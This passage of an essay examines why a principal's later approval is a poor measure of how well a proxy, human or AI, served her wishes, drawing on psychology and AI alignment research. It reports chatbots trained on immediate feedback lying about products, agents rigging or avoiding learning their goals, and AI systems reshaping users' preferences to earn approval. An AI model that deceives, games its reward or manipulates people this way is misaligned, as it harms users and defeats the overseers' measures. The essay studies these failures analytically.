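Liang and colleagues make the argument precise by defining EU(s, z), the benefit a person can expect if the true state of the world is s and a conversation with a chatbot has left her in state of mind z. Her immediate feedback reflects the average of EU(s, z) over the states she believes possible, and those beliefs depend on z. Hindsight feedback averages the same quantity over states drawn from a separate model of the world, which the conversation cannot influence. In both cases, z affects what she buys, but it affects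 how good she expects the purchase to be only when feedback is immediate.

Waiting for real consequences would be slow, and exposing people to bad ones would be unethical, so Liang and colleagues simulate them. In their main experiment, a chatbot advises a customer, played by a larger language model, who can see the prices of several products but not their features. The customer talks to the chatbot, decides what to buy, learns whether the product has the feature it needed, and only then gives feedback. Liang and colleagues argue that the simulated outcomes need not be perfectly accurate, because the chatbot has no incentive to manipulate errors that do not depend on its replies.

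For comparison, other chatbots were trained on feedback that customers gave before learning the outcome. As training went on, customers' satisfaction rose while their actual benefit fell until it was negative. In one example, a customer needed a television with 8K resolution, but none of the three on sale had it. The chatbot trained on immediate feedback said that two did, and the customer bought one. The chatbot trained with hindsight said that none did, and the customer bought nothing.

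Liang and colleagues then tested the trained chatbots on 200 people. Each participant received a requirement, such as 8K resolution, questioned one of the two chatbots, chose whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers could return what they had bought. True utility was 1 for a suitable purchase, 0 for no purchase and −1 for an unsuitable purchase. A suitable purchase scored less than 1 if price mattered and a cheaper suitable product was available.

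| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The first ratings were almost the same, so on those alone the two chatbots would have seemed equally good. In the ten scenarios used, the rate of false statements was 80 percent for the chatbot trained on immediate feedback and zero for the chatbot trained with hindsight. Training with hindsight also helped beyond shopping. It improved the original models' performance on TruthfulQA, a general test of truthfulness, while training on immediate feedback made it worse.

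A strong argument against asking a principal for her approval while she is still away is that she has to rely on her assistant's description. If he phones in July to say that he has found an excellent builder, she can judge the builder only by what he tells her until she returns in September and can look at the wall.

### Judging a benefit and recalling a wish

The results of Liang and colleagues are compatible with the evidence on outcome bias because the two concern different judgments. The researchers had assigned the shoppers' wishes, and learning the outcome corrected a false belief about whether the television met a known requirement. Someone scoring a proxy's accuracy usually doesn't know what the principal would have chosen, even though he can find out what the proxy bought and how well the purchase works.

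The outcomes also differed in whether anyone could have known them in advance. The television either had 8K resolution at the time of the purchase or did not, and an honest chatbot could have said which. In Brownback and Kuhn's game, nobody could have known how the die would land. If a principal discovers in September that the builder had no qualifications, that bears on how well her assistant did the job, because he could have checked in July. Discovering that there was a storm in August should not change her opinion of him at all, because he could not have checked for that in July.

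Luck is also a smaller problem in training, where it tends to average out over thousands of ratings if the ratings reflect how much people gained or lost. A principal's review covers far fewer decisions, and a yes or no doesn't record the size of a loss.

Suppose the assistant buys a dishwasher in July from a listing that describes it as quiet, and it turns out to be very loud. After using it for a month, the principal can judge whether it was a good purchase, but she can't reliably say whether she would have picked it from the listing in July, because she can no longer read the listing without thinking of the noise. What she has learned is useful for scoring the purchase against her wishes on return, but scoring it against what she would have chosen at the time requires evidence from before she knew about the noise.

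### Approval that follows luck

A scorer can look for outcome bias in approval data without knowing what the principal wanted. He takes decisions that were equivalent when the proxy made them, with the same kind of choice, similar odds and similar stakes, and compares her approval rate for those that turned out well with her rate for those that turned out badly. If she were judging by her earlier wishes, the two rates should be about the same. For the gambling assistant, they are 90 percent and 30 percent respectively.

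The scorer should group the decisions using records from the time, preferably without seeing the outcomes, because his own hindsight bias may otherwise make the failures look riskier than they were. He also needs enough failures to compare. With 40 successes and only ten failures, a gap between approval rates of 90 and 70 percent could easily be due to chance. Each principal is worth checking separately, because Loewenfeld estimates that almost all principals are either close to fully outcome-biased or close to fully unbiased, so an average of other people may describe hardly anyone.

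If the two rates are the same, the scorer has found no sign of outcome bias, but he still can't treat the principal's approvals as matches. A principal who approves everything will have equal rates even if many of the decisions went against her wishes.

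## Why people defend decisions they did not make

Suppose the principal's sofa breaks in July while she is away, and her assistant has to choose a grey or a blue replacement at the same price. The principal would have picked blue, but she comes home in September to a grey sofa. Nothing has gone wrong with it, so neither good nor bad luck should affect how she judges the choice. She may still defend it to visitors, saying that grey goes with everything and hides the dirt.

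Psychologists have studied this sort of justification since the 1950s, but mostly in people who had made the choice themselves, and the principal didn't choose the sofa. Some of the findings depend on a person having made the choice, or at least believing they did, so they may be of little use to a scorer trying to understand her. Others require only that the person has to live with the result.

### Choice blindness

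In a 2005 experiment, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face they found more attractive. The researchers then showed people the face they had chosen and asked them to explain the choice, but on some trials they secretly swapped in the rejected face. People noticed only 13 percent of the swaps at the time, and often gave reasons for preferring a face they had just turned down. The researchers called this choice blindness. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) reports a computer version in which 32 people in Singapore noticed 27 of 160 swaps, or 17 percent.

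Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tried the same trick on people doing the kind of rating work that companies use to train chatbots. Fifty people recruited online each picked the better reply in 20 pairs of AI replies. On ten of the pairs, they then saw a single reply under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and had to write down why they preferred it. They saw the reply they had picked for six of those pairs and the one they had rejected for the other four. The page didn't label the reply A or B, and participants could not look back at the pair.

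The six honest trials meant that a request for reasons did not give a swap away. Wu also randomized which reply appeared on which side, and had AI raters sort the written reasons without telling them which swaps participants had noticed. A participant counted as noticing only if he or she wrote that this was not the reply selected. Calling the reply poor was not enough. Across the 200 swaps, the reasons fell into four groups:

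| What the participant wrote | Swaps | Share |
|---|---|---|
| That this was not the reply they had picked | 18 | 9% |
| Reasons that fit the reply they had picked | 69 | 34.5% |
| Reasons that fit the swapped reply | 42 | 21% |
| Something too vague to fit either | 71 | 35.5% |

Participants did not object to 91 percent of the swaps, but they clearly defended the swapped text in only about a fifth of cases. One participant had picked a reply explaining how people came to associate Lucifer with the planet Venus. The reply swapped in for it called Lucifer itself a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate. More often, participants praised the reply they had actually picked while looking at the other one, or wrote something like "Good response. I like it".

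Researchers disagree about how unaware of the swap these people are. Wu cites Grassi and colleagues (2025), who measured people's pupils and concluded that some people who report nothing have registered the swap. In Wu's study, 40 percent of participants showed some awareness, including nine who never objected during the task but described the swap in a questionnaire afterwards. In Singapore, 12 of the 32 participants objected at the time and another 12 reported a problem when asked later, although Taya and colleagues warn that some of these later reports may be guesses.

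Wu thinks the dispute makes no difference to AI training, because someone who notices and keeps quiet produces the same wrong label as someone who notices nothing. It makes no difference to a count of approvals either, but it matters to a scorer who wants to find out what the principal originally preferred. If the principal has only kept quiet, she still has her earlier preference and a better question might bring it out, but asking again won't help if she has adopted the new preference as her own.

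Some people do seem to adopt decisions they did not make. Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, had 140 people state their opinions on political issues, then secretly reversed some of the answers and asked them to confirm what they had said. Participants corrected only half of the reversals. Their attitudes shifted, and the shift lasted at least a week. Wu also cites earlier experiments in which swapping faces influenced people's later choices and reversing their political answers changed how they intended to vote.

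The change may not last for faces. Taya and colleagues measured how much more attractive people rated the face they had really chosen than the one they had rejected. About six minutes after the choices, the gap was 0.68 standard deviations where participants had not had to explain their choice, 0.91 where they had explained their real choice, and 0.38 where they had explained a swapped one. So even after a swap, people on average still preferred the face they had first picked, but less strongly. Two weeks later the gaps were 0.54, 0.58 and 0.55 respectively, and the differences could easily have been chance. Changes in political opinions may last longer than changes in opinions of strangers' faces, but two small experiments with different delays aren't enough to establish that.

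A principal who knows that her assistant picked the sofa is not in this position, because nobody has told her that she chose it. She gets closer to it when the assistant's notes describe his decisions as hers. If one of 200 items reads "moved your dentist's appointment to the morning, as you prefer", she will probably not challenge it even if she prefers afternoons, and she may start to believe that she prefers mornings. Most of Wu's participants probably had weak preferences, since their choices agreed with earlier raters' only 56 percent of the time. Most items on a list of household decisions matter about as little to the principal.

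### Liking what one has chosen

Much older studies test whether people come to like an option more because they chose it, without deceiving them about which one they chose. In the usual experiment, the free-choice paradigm that Brehm introduced in 1956, people rate a set of items such as records or holiday destinations, choose between two they rated about equally, and later rate everything again. Typically, the chosen item's rating rises and the rejected item's rating falls. Psychologists call this the spreading of alternatives, and for decades they took it as proof that choosing changes preferences.

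Chen and Risen objected in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010) that the ratings would spread apart even if nobody's preferences changed. A rating is a noisy measure of how much someone likes a thing. Suppose a woman's real liking for Crete is 6 out of 10 and for Norway is 8, but on the day of the experiment she happens to rate both at 7. The experimenter thinks she is indifferent and asks her to choose. She will probably choose Norway, because she really likes it more. When she rates them again, her ratings will on average be nearer her real liking, say 8 for Norway and 6 for Crete.

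The spread is the change in the chosen item's rating minus the change in the rejected one's, here (8 − 7) − (6 − 7) = 2. She liked Norway more all along, although the spread makes it look as if choosing Norway made her like it more. The experimenter learned from her choice something that the first ratings had not shown. The argument assumes only that ratings are imperfect but unbiased, and that people's choices partly follow their preferences.

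Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, simulated participants with fixed preferences and added random noise to their ratings. The ratings of chosen and rejected options still spread apart, as the theory of cognitive dissonance predicts. On that theory, it is uncomfortable to have chosen something with faults, so people relieve the discomfort by thinking better of it. The simulation also produced a large spread for difficult choices and almost none for easy ones, a pattern psychologists had regarded as strong evidence for the theory.

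Chen and Risen corrected for the artifact by having a comparison group rate the items twice before choosing. The choice can't have influenced those ratings, so any spread in this group must be the artifact. If the spread were 0.9 points in the usual order and 0.6 in the comparison group, only the remaining 0.3 could be the effect of choosing.

In Chen and Risen's first experiment, nothing was left after this subtraction. In their second, which made the choice more important to participants, the remainder fell just short of statistical significance. Izuma and Murayama pooled four studies that dealt with the artifact properly and estimated the effect of choosing at 0.26 standard deviations. An earlier review, which included studies that didn't, estimated it at 0.61.

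Later tests have mostly found that some effect remains. In *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman combined the results of experiments free of the artifact and concluded that choosing does change preferences. But *Do Choices Affect Preferences?* describes an experiment in which participants had to compare the items directly, and it found no sign that choosing changed what they liked. The effect is probably real but small.

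Salti, El Karoui and colleagues (2014), in *Cognitive Dissonance Resolution Is Related to Episodic Memory*, found that the effect also depends on remembering the choice. Their 48 participants rated holiday destinations on an eight-point scale, chose between them, and rated them again. Half of the participants saw reminders such as "you chose it" during the second rating. After subtracting the artifact, the spread between chosen and rejected destinations was 0.64 points with reminders and 0.25 without. Without reminders, the spread appeared only for choices that participants remembered. A returning principal who reviews a list of decisions is reminded of each one, so if the effect applies to her at all, it is likely to appear in her review.

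### Choices made by a computer

Experimenters can also avoid the artifact by using a choice that carries no information about preference. In a 2010 experiment by Sharot and colleagues, which Izuma and Murayama describe, participants believed they were choosing by instinct between two holiday destinations that had flashed on a screen too briefly to see. The screen had actually shown strings of nonsense letters. The experimenters then told the participants which destination they had "chosen", and the participants liked it more than before. When a computer made the random choice instead, their liking didn't change.

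*I Choose, Therefore I Like* (Nakamura and Kawabata, 2013) reports a similar result with faces. Twenty people rated faces higher after wrongly coming to think they had picked them as the ones they preferred. Ratings did not rise when other participants thought they had picked the rounder face or the one they liked less. In a last experiment, the researchers explained the deception to 22 people before the second ratings, and ratings of the "chosen" faces still rose. That experiment was small, and the difference between chosen and unchosen faces was not quite significant. If the result holds, a principal whose assistant has persuaded her that she asked for grey might still like grey after he admits that she didn't.

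The computer condition is more like the principal's usual situation, in which she knows that someone else decided. Its results suggest that people don't come to like an option more merely because something selected it for them. Sharot (2012) repeated the comparison between people's own choices and a computer's, and asked for new ratings two and a half to three years later. The long delay makes that study hard to interpret. Participants made one set of choices on the first day and a second set, used to measure the artifact, about three years later, after the new ratings. Izuma and Murayama point out that the artifact may not have been the same size in both sets.

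But an assistant is supposed to choose what the principal would like, not choose at random, and research on memory suggests that this makes a difference.

### Options picked in one's best interest

People remember their own choices too favourably. In *Misremembrance of Options Past*, Mather, Shafir and Johnson had people choose between two options and later asked which features had belonged to which. Participants credited more good features to the option they had chosen, and sometimes more bad ones to the option they had rejected, whether or not the features had belonged there. The bias depends on which option people think they chose. In *Memory attributions for choices*, Henkel and Mather falsely reminded some participants that they had picked an option they had turned down, and their memories favoured that option.

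In *The role of free choice in memory for past decisions* (Benney and Henkel, 2006), some participants chose between two options, and the experimenters assigned an option to the rest. They told some of these people that the assignment was random, and others that they had used the person's personality profile to pick the option in their best interest. People who thought the assignment was random showed no bias towards what they had received. People who thought the option had been picked for them were biased towards it, as were those who had chosen for themselves. Similar experiments with random assignment have also found no favourable bias. People in those experiments remembered the assigned house or flatmate a little better than the alternative, including the bad features.

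People probably defend decisions others made for them because they reasonably infer that the chosen option was better. Someone who chose a flat and can't quite remember which one had the sunny kitchen will guess that it was the one she chose, since she presumably had good reasons for choosing it. She would have no grounds for that guess if a coin toss had decided, but she would if the decision had been made by someone who knows her tastes. The principal with the grey sofa may not remember much about the blue one in the shop's catalogue, but she knows that her assistant is careful and was trying to please her, so she supposes that the blue one must have had something wrong with it.

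This is the closest evidence for a principal who never chose, but it is weak. Benney and Henkel tested memory for features, which is not the same as approval, and their participants had only a made-up personality profile to trust. Still, if the explanation is right, a proxy's reputation will inflate his score. A principal who trusts her assistant will give him the benefit of the doubt about the options he rejected, approve more of his decisions, and trust him more as a result. A second assistant who made the same 200 decisions without that reputation would get a lower approval rate.

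Cognitive dissonance could also play a part. She chose the assistant, so admitting that he misjudged the sofa might mean admitting that she misjudged him. This is a guess, and some of the evidence on dissonance is in question. *When Replication Fails* (Sleegers, 2024) discusses a failed replication of another standard dissonance experiment and raises serious doubts about whether that method is reliable.

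### Rationalizing what has taken effect

People also justify outcomes that nobody chose with them in mind. Kay, Jimenez and Jost (2002), in *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo*, found that people adjust how desirable they consider a future political event, even though they are not responsible for it. Laurin (2018), in *Inaugurating Rationalization*, studied what happens when such an event becomes a reality.

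Laurin surveyed people in San Francisco about a ban on selling water in plastic bottles. Those who answered on the Tuesday after the ban began viewed it more favourably than those who answered on the Tuesday before. The two groups were made up of different people, though, so their views may have differed to begin with.

A second study followed the same people over time. Shortly before Ontario banned smoking in parks and on restaurant patios, smokers there reported how much of their smoking they did in various places. Laurin questioned some of them again just before the ban, and their answers did not change. Those questioned again after the ban recalled doing less of their smoking in the banned places than they had first reported. They seem to have played down how much the ban affected them. Similarly, after her assistant has let her spare room to a lodger, a principal could decide that she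 never used it much anyway.

In the third study, Laurin surveyed Americans twice before Donald Trump's inauguration in 2017 and again within three days of it. Their attitudes to his presidency improved once he took office. The Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect* reports that this tended to be true even of people who had wanted another candidate and of people who thought he had performed badly at the ceremony. The more real the presidency felt, the more their attitudes improved. Laurin thinks people rationalize what they feel stuck with, and that they feel more stuck once it has begun.

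None of these people had chosen what they came to accept, and some had opposed it. That makes the studies more relevant than the free-choice experiments to a principal who returns in September, when most of her assistant's decisions have taken effect. But a law or a president is much harder to get rid of than a sofa, and the improvement in attitudes doesn't mean that opponents became supporters. A similar change might move a principal from mild disapproval to acceptance, but probably not to enthusiasm.

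Some of this approval also has a more flattering explanation. Granulo and colleagues found that resistance to new policies, such as limits on cars in cities, drops once the policies are in force. According to the British Psychological Society's *Unpopular policies get an easier ride once passed* (2025), they attribute this to people having a stronger sense beforehand of what they personally stand to lose, which makes them angry. A principal may likewise have dreaded having a lodger and then found that she hardly notices him. Her approval is then sincere and perhaps well founded, but it isn't evidence that she would have agreed to a lodger in July.

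### Decisions that are costly to undo

The cost of undoing a decision can raise approval without any self-deception. Suppose a proxy buys the grey sofa when the blue one is worth $100 more to the principal. Exchanging them would cost $150 in collection and delivery, so she should keep the grey one. If the scorer asks whether she is content with the decision, she may well say yes, meaning that she doesn't want to change it now.

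Even a clear-headed principal will keep a mismatched choice whenever undoing it costs more than she would gain. Suppose her losses from her assistant's mismatched purchases are spread evenly between $0 and $200. She will keep a quarter of them if undoing each one costs $50, and three quarters if it costs $150. Anyone who counts keeping a purchase as approval will conclude that the assistant understands her much better when he buys heavy furniture, which is expensive to return, than when he buys small items that are cheap to return.

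Money already spent is different, because she can't get it back whatever she decides. If the assistant has paid a non-refundable $400 deposit for a pottery course, the deposit shouldn't affect whether she goes. People often let money they can't recover affect their decisions, which is called the sunk-cost effect. In the best-known experiment, which Arkes and Blumer published in 1985, a university theatre charged some season-ticket buyers full price and gave others, chosen at random, a discount. Those who paid full price went to more plays in the first half of the season.

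That evidence shows whether people who spent their own money on their own plans used what they had bought, not whether they approved of having bought it. A principal could go to the pottery course every week because of the deposit and be furious with her assistant each time. On the other hand, "at least it wasn't wasted" is an easy answer when someone asks whether a decision was right. A sunk cost is therefore a plausible reason for inflated approval, but the case for it is weaker than the case for reversal costs, which follows from simple arithmetic.

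People might also approve of a decision more when nobody can undo it. In a 2002 study by Gilbert and Ebert, photography students chose which of two of their own prints to keep. Students who could not change their minds later liked their print more than students who had a few days to swap it. The suggested reason is that people start looking for the good in a thing once they are stuck with it. Again, these people had chosen for themselves, and had also taken the photographs. Izuma and Murayama urge caution about older free-choice experiments that compared reversible with irreversible choices. The comparison may be sound if people were assigned to the two conditions at random, but reversibility could also change how noisy the ratings are, and noise alone can alter the gap between ratings of the chosen and rejected options.

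*Reactance versus rationalization*, an earlier paper by Laurin and colleagues, is a better guide for a principal who didn't choose. The researchers told people about a restriction on their freedom. Those who heard that it was certain to come into effect viewed it more favourably than a comparison group did. Those who heard that there was a small chance it would not come into effect viewed it less favourably than the comparison group did and valued the freedom more, a response that psychologists call reactance.

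Suppose the assistant has signed the principal up for a two-year phone contract. If she reviews it during the cooling-off period, when she can still cancel, she may resent it more than if he had asked her beforehand. If she reviews it a month later, she may resent it less. Her approval would then be too low in the first case and too high in the second, so a scorer can't get a neutral verdict just by having her review everything while she can still cancel. Both effects come from restrictions, however, so the assistant's choice of dishwasher tablets is unlikely to produce either.

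### Signs of rationalization in approval data

The simplest sign is approval that rises as decisions become harder to reverse. Among similar purchases, a scorer can compare her approval rates for those she can return free, those with a return fee, and those she can't return at all. A rise alone proves little, because she may be sensibly keeping things that are not worth sending back, or the assistant may have taken more care over purchases he knew were final, so more of them match her wishes.

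To remove her practical reason for keeping things, the scorer can ask: "If swapping this for the other one cost you nothing, would you?" To allow for the assistant's care, he can look for purchases that happened to become final before she reviewed them. If the shops accept returns for 30 days and she reviews the list on 15 September, she can return what the assistant bought in late August but not what he bought early in the month. The assistant had no reason to take more care in one week than in the other. If she would keep 18 of 20 of the earlier purchases but only 12 of 20 of the later ones, even with a free swap, the likely reason is that she has come to accept the things she can't return. With only 40 purchases, the difference could still be due to chance. She has also had longer to get used to the earlier ones, so the scorer should leave out anything she didn't see until she came home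 or compare purchases made only a few days apart.

The scorer can test for the effect of sunk costs with a similar comparison. She picks decisions that are equally easy to undo, such as courses the user can drop without a further fee, and checks whether the user approves more often when the assistant has already spent more.

A scorer can also test this with decisions that have not yet taken effect. If a new cleaner starts on 1 October, the scorer can ask the principal on 30 September what she thinks of the arrangement, and ask again on the morning of 1 October, before the cleaner has done any work. She will have learned nothing overnight about how well he cleans, so if she is more favourable the second time across several such decisions, she probably changed her mind because the arrangements had begun.

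The scorer can also vary how the list describes the decisions. He might include the assistant's note that he picked this option with her in mind in a random half of the items, and give only the facts in the other half. If she approves more of the items with notes, some of her approval comes from her trust in the assistant. The scorer should remove phrases like "as you prefer" from every item unless there is a record of her stating that preference.

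Finally, he can ask for reasons and compare them with the options the assistant turned down. Fluency doesn't help him, since Wu found that the reasons people gave for swapped replies were as long as their genuine ones and took as long to write. The content of the reasons is more useful. If the principal says she is happy with the grey sofa because she needed a washable cover, and only the blue one had a washable cover, she has approved the grey sofa for a reason that would have led her to choose the blue one.

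## When the proxy's conduct changes what the principal wants

When a principal talks herself into liking a grey sofa, the change in her preference is mostly her own doing. But her proxy can also change what she wants, even unintentionally, through what he does while she is away and what he tells her about it afterwards. Her approval is then sincere, but she wants what she got partly because of what he did.

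### Circumstances, information and tastes

Suppose that in July the assistant gives up the principal's rented parking space near her office, which she would have kept, and buys her an annual rail pass. In September she takes the train and says she prefers it, because driving would now mean hunting for somewhere to park. The assistant made the train the better choice by changing her circumstances, not her tastes or her beliefs about trains.

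He can also change what she knows. Suppose he hires a new accountant and tells her that the other candidate had poor reviews. This is true, but the candidate had only two reviews, and one was about the waiting room, not the accounting. She approves, as most people would if they had heard only what he told her.

Finally, a proxy can change the principal's tastes or values. Suppose she lets an AI agent choose the music she hears when she travels. The agent plays more and more jazz, which she used to be indifferent to, and by September she loves it. She would lose nothing by switching to other music, but she would still choose jazz.

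A scorer can partly correct for the rail pass by asking which she would choose if she still had the parking space and no pass. He can correct for the accountant by showing her both reviews. The jazz is harder to correct for, because she can't go back to the taste she had in June. Hiding the agent's choices from her won't help, since she would now pick jazz anyway.

This kind of influence can make a persuasive proxy score higher than a more accurate one. Suppose a proxy matches the principal's earlier wishes in a share m of his decisions, and she comes to want what he chose in a share q of the rest. If he is scored against her wishes when she returns, he gets m + (1 − m)q. With m at 50 percent and q at 60 percent, he scores 80 percent, while a proxy who matched her earlier wishes in 70 percent of decisions and influenced none of them would score 70 percent.

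### Learning a goal and choosing it

Computer scientists face the same problem when they design AI systems that learn what people want while already acting for them. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates it with a child who is torn between becoming a banker or a doctor and will settle the matter by asking one parent. That parent's answer becomes the child's goal. Each goal is a reward function, a rule that gives every possible outcome a score. Banking is the easier goal to satisfy, so the child will get 10 points if the goal is banking and 1 point if it is medicine.

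Suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". A child who wants the most points asks the mother. The child has chosen the answer by choosing whom to ask, though this looks like taking advice. Armstrong and colleagues call such a process riggable. A process is unriggable only when E[R | π] is the same for every π, where π is the learner's policy, or plan of action, and E[R | π] is the average reward function the learner will end up with under that policy. In this example, E[R | π] is the banker's reward function if the child asks the mother and the doctor's if the child asks the father.

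A stricter condition is that the process be uninfluenceable, which means that the right goal depends only on facts about the world that the learner can discover but not alter. In symbols,

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) P(μ | h),

where h is everything the learner has done and seen, μ is a way the world might be, and the sum runs over all the possible worlds. P(R | μ) links each world to the right goal, and nothing the learner does can change that link. The learner's actions only affect P(μ | h), its evidence about which world it is in. If the parents always agree, and the child doesn't know which career they favour, asking either of them is simply a way to find out.

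An unriggable process can still go badly wrong, because it only has to be right on average. Armstrong and colleagues imagine an agent that will play chess as white or black depending on a coin toss, with a reward for winning. Before the toss, it can reverse the rule so that it is rewarded for losing. Either way, the chance that it will be rewarded for a white win is one half, so the process is unriggable. The agent will still reverse the rule, because losing at chess is much easier than winning.

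With a riggable process, an agent may even accept a loss by every standard it might adopt. If asking the mother costs the child a point, the child still asks her and gets 9, even though asking the father would cost nothing whichever career turned out to be right. An agent may also avoid learning. In one of the simulations, both parents would have said "doctor", but the agent never asked. Its rules treated the two careers as equally likely to be right until it asked, so it went for the money and credited itself with 4.9 points. By the correct measure it got −0.1, while an agent with an uninfluenceable process got 0.9. An assistant does much the same when they avoid phoning the principal because they suspect she would refuse an expensive repair.

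Armstrong and colleagues use the example of an envelope to explain their remedy. If people tell an AI system to maximise whatever reward someone wrote in an envelope an hour ago, it can't influence the contents. If the instruction refers to what the envelope will contain in an hour, the system can write its own reward. It can't do this if the instruction refers to what someone would have written in an hour had nobody switched the system on.

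If the principal records a sealed answer before she learns what the proxy did, and where he cannot see it, his conduct can no longer change that answer. It can still influence her approval on return, which she has not yet given. Nobody can observe what she would have chosen in week five if someone had asked her and the proxy had never touched the matter.

Armstrong and colleagues expect almost any process that people can modify while it is running to be riggable. The remedy therefore requires people to settle a great deal in advance, but a principal in June can't foresee everything.

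### Eight ways to serve someone who changes

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, model the person's changes directly. They start from the Markov decision process, a standard model of acting step by step. At each step, a system in state s takes an action a, which leads to a new state s′ with a probability that depends only on s and a. A reward function, normally fixed, scores each step. Carroll and colleagues add θ, the person's cognitive state, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. The reward becomes R_θ(s, a, s′), so the same step can score well under one θ and badly under another. The probability of what happens next becomes T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), so an action can change the person as well as the world.

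In one example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob hates the idea at first and scores the first exposure at −100. That exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he scores each later one at +100. Over three steps the total is +100, more than the system gets by leaving him alone. A system that adds up Bob's reactions as he has them will therefore convert him, although he never wanted it to. No plan is best by both his original standards and his new ones.

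Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer might give such a system.

| Objective | Whose judgment counts | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each step | It pays to make the person easier to please |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | It can lock the person in, or make them miserable later |
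| Natural shifts reward | The person's at each step, as it would have been without the AI | It gives up on helping the person develop further, and can still cause unwanted influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each step, with no influence allowed | There is often nothing left to do |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, looking one step ahead | Influence that works at once still pays, as with clickbait |
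| Privileged reward | That of one set of wishes which somebody has declared correct | Somebody has to make that choice, and pursuing those wishes can change the person for the worse |
| ParetoUD | That of every version the person might become | Often only doing nothing passes |

ParetoUD selects only from plans that are "unambiguously desirable". A plan π meets this condition if EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(doing nothing) for every version θ the person could become, where EU_θ is the total reward that version would expect from the plan. ParetoUD then picks a plan for which no alternative is better for one version without being worse for another. This protects every version of Bob, but because the two Bobs disagree about conspiracy theories, the system can only leave him alone.

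Final reward is the closest of the eight to scoring a proxy by later approval, and Carroll and colleagues think it gives a system "carte blanche" to influence people. Converting Bob is worthwhile even over a single step, because only the converted Bob judges it. In a milder example, Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. An assistant trained to maximise her eventual satisfaction might soothe her worries about her health and order the fast food. She would end up truly satisfied, though she might have been horrified by this outcome when she gave the instructions.

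Relying on the person's first wishes is not safe either. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An assistant serving his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there even though he was unhappy.

Derek's case is less of a problem for a scorer than for someone who has to decide what the assistant should do. The scorer only needs to know what Derek wanted at the start and whether the assistant acted on it, and Derek's becoming a poet doesn't change the record of his earlier ambition. The scorer doesn't have to decide whether Derek's earlier or later wishes should prevail, as long as the scorer has stated which wishes are the target and has sound evidence of them.

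### Evidence the decision could not have affected

A scorer judges a decision by comparing what the proxy did, A, with what the principal wanted, W. He can't see W, so he relies on some evidence E. If E depends on W and on nothing that A caused, then agreement between A and E is a reason to think that A matched W. If A also affects E, the two may agree because the proxy judged the principal's wishes correctly or because the decision itself produced the favourable evidence. Counting more approvals won't show which explanation is right.

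So the action being scored should not affect the evidence about the target. The scorer can check this by asking whether the evidence would have been the same if the proxy had chosen differently. The principal's praise for jazz fails this test, because if the proxy had played folk music all summer, she might have come home praising folk. The test applies only to evidence of her earlier wishes, not to whether she should now keep or undo something.

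Suppose the assistant has the principal's lawn paved. The links between his decision and her verdict run as follows:

action → outcome → explanation → changed preference → approval

The paving gives her a tidy yard that nobody has to mow. In September the assistant explains that the lawn was dying anyway. Over the following weeks she finds that she likes having her Saturdays free, and she begins to think of herself as someone who never cared for gardening. Then a scorer asks whether she approves of the paving, and she says yes. Her answer depends on all of these earlier steps, each of which resulted from the paving.

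Now suppose that in May, before the assistant had thought of paving, she had written on a card that she would not pave the lawn even if it needed reseeding. The paving can't have affected what she wrote, because she wrote it first. The card must also be hidden from the assistant. If he had read it and left the lawn alone, he would have matched her answer only because he had seen it.

*Can an AI Evaluate a Mind It Has Already Helped Change?* (Kim, 2026) applies the same reasoning to AI systems that infer people's mental states. Suppose a system infers from someone's language that she is anxious, and changes its questions and recommendations as a result. If she later describes herself as anxious, the system may have detected her anxiety, caused it, or taught her to use the word. A second opinion from a clinician who has already seen the system's conclusion isn't independent. For the same reason,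 if the principal's sister has spent the summer hearing the assistant's side, she is a poor witness to what the principal would have wanted.

Influence can also make an accurate proxy look worse. In Kim's example, a system correctly predicts that someone will withdraw from other people, then helps her so effectively that she doesn't. Similarly, an assistant may rightly judge that the principal wants no evening engagements and decline them all. She comes back so well rested that she would now enjoy a few, and reproaches him for turning them down.

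Sealing the principal's answer just before each decision may be too late if the proxy has already influenced her. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2025) had people judge whether an array of 12 faces was more sad or more happy, then showed them a biased AI system's answer and let them change their own. People changed their answer on about 33 percent of the trials where the AI's answer differed from theirs, and on 0.3 percent of those where it matched. They gave their first answer on each trial before seeing the AI's, but that answer could still reflect what they had picked up on earlier trials. Glickman and Sharot also measured people's judgments before any contact with the AI, and found that interacting with it increased their bias. If an AI agent has been playing the principal jazz since June, her sealed answer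 about an August concert can't be influenced by the agent's decision to buy the ticket, but it may still be influenced by the previous two months of jazz.

The question can influence her too. Kanwal and Tran argue in *Constructive Alignment* (2026) that asking people for their preferences helps form those preferences. They cite the finding that people favour a medical treatment more when told how many patients survive than when told how many die, even though the odds are the same. So a sealed answer doesn't perfectly record a wish she already had. But the effect of the wording is at least separate from the proxy's decision, as long as the proxy doesn't write the questions.

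### Co-designed agents and their owners

An approval rating and a separate check can give quite different impressions of the same proxy. *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, the household energy study whose interview script came up earlier, had 12 participants. Its author, Michael Fell of University College London, wrote a description of each person from a survey, and an AI model used it to answer questions on that person's behalf. In an interview, participants corrected the description and compared the agent's answers to three scenarios with their own. Where the answers clearly differed, Fell updated the description from what they had said and ran the test again.

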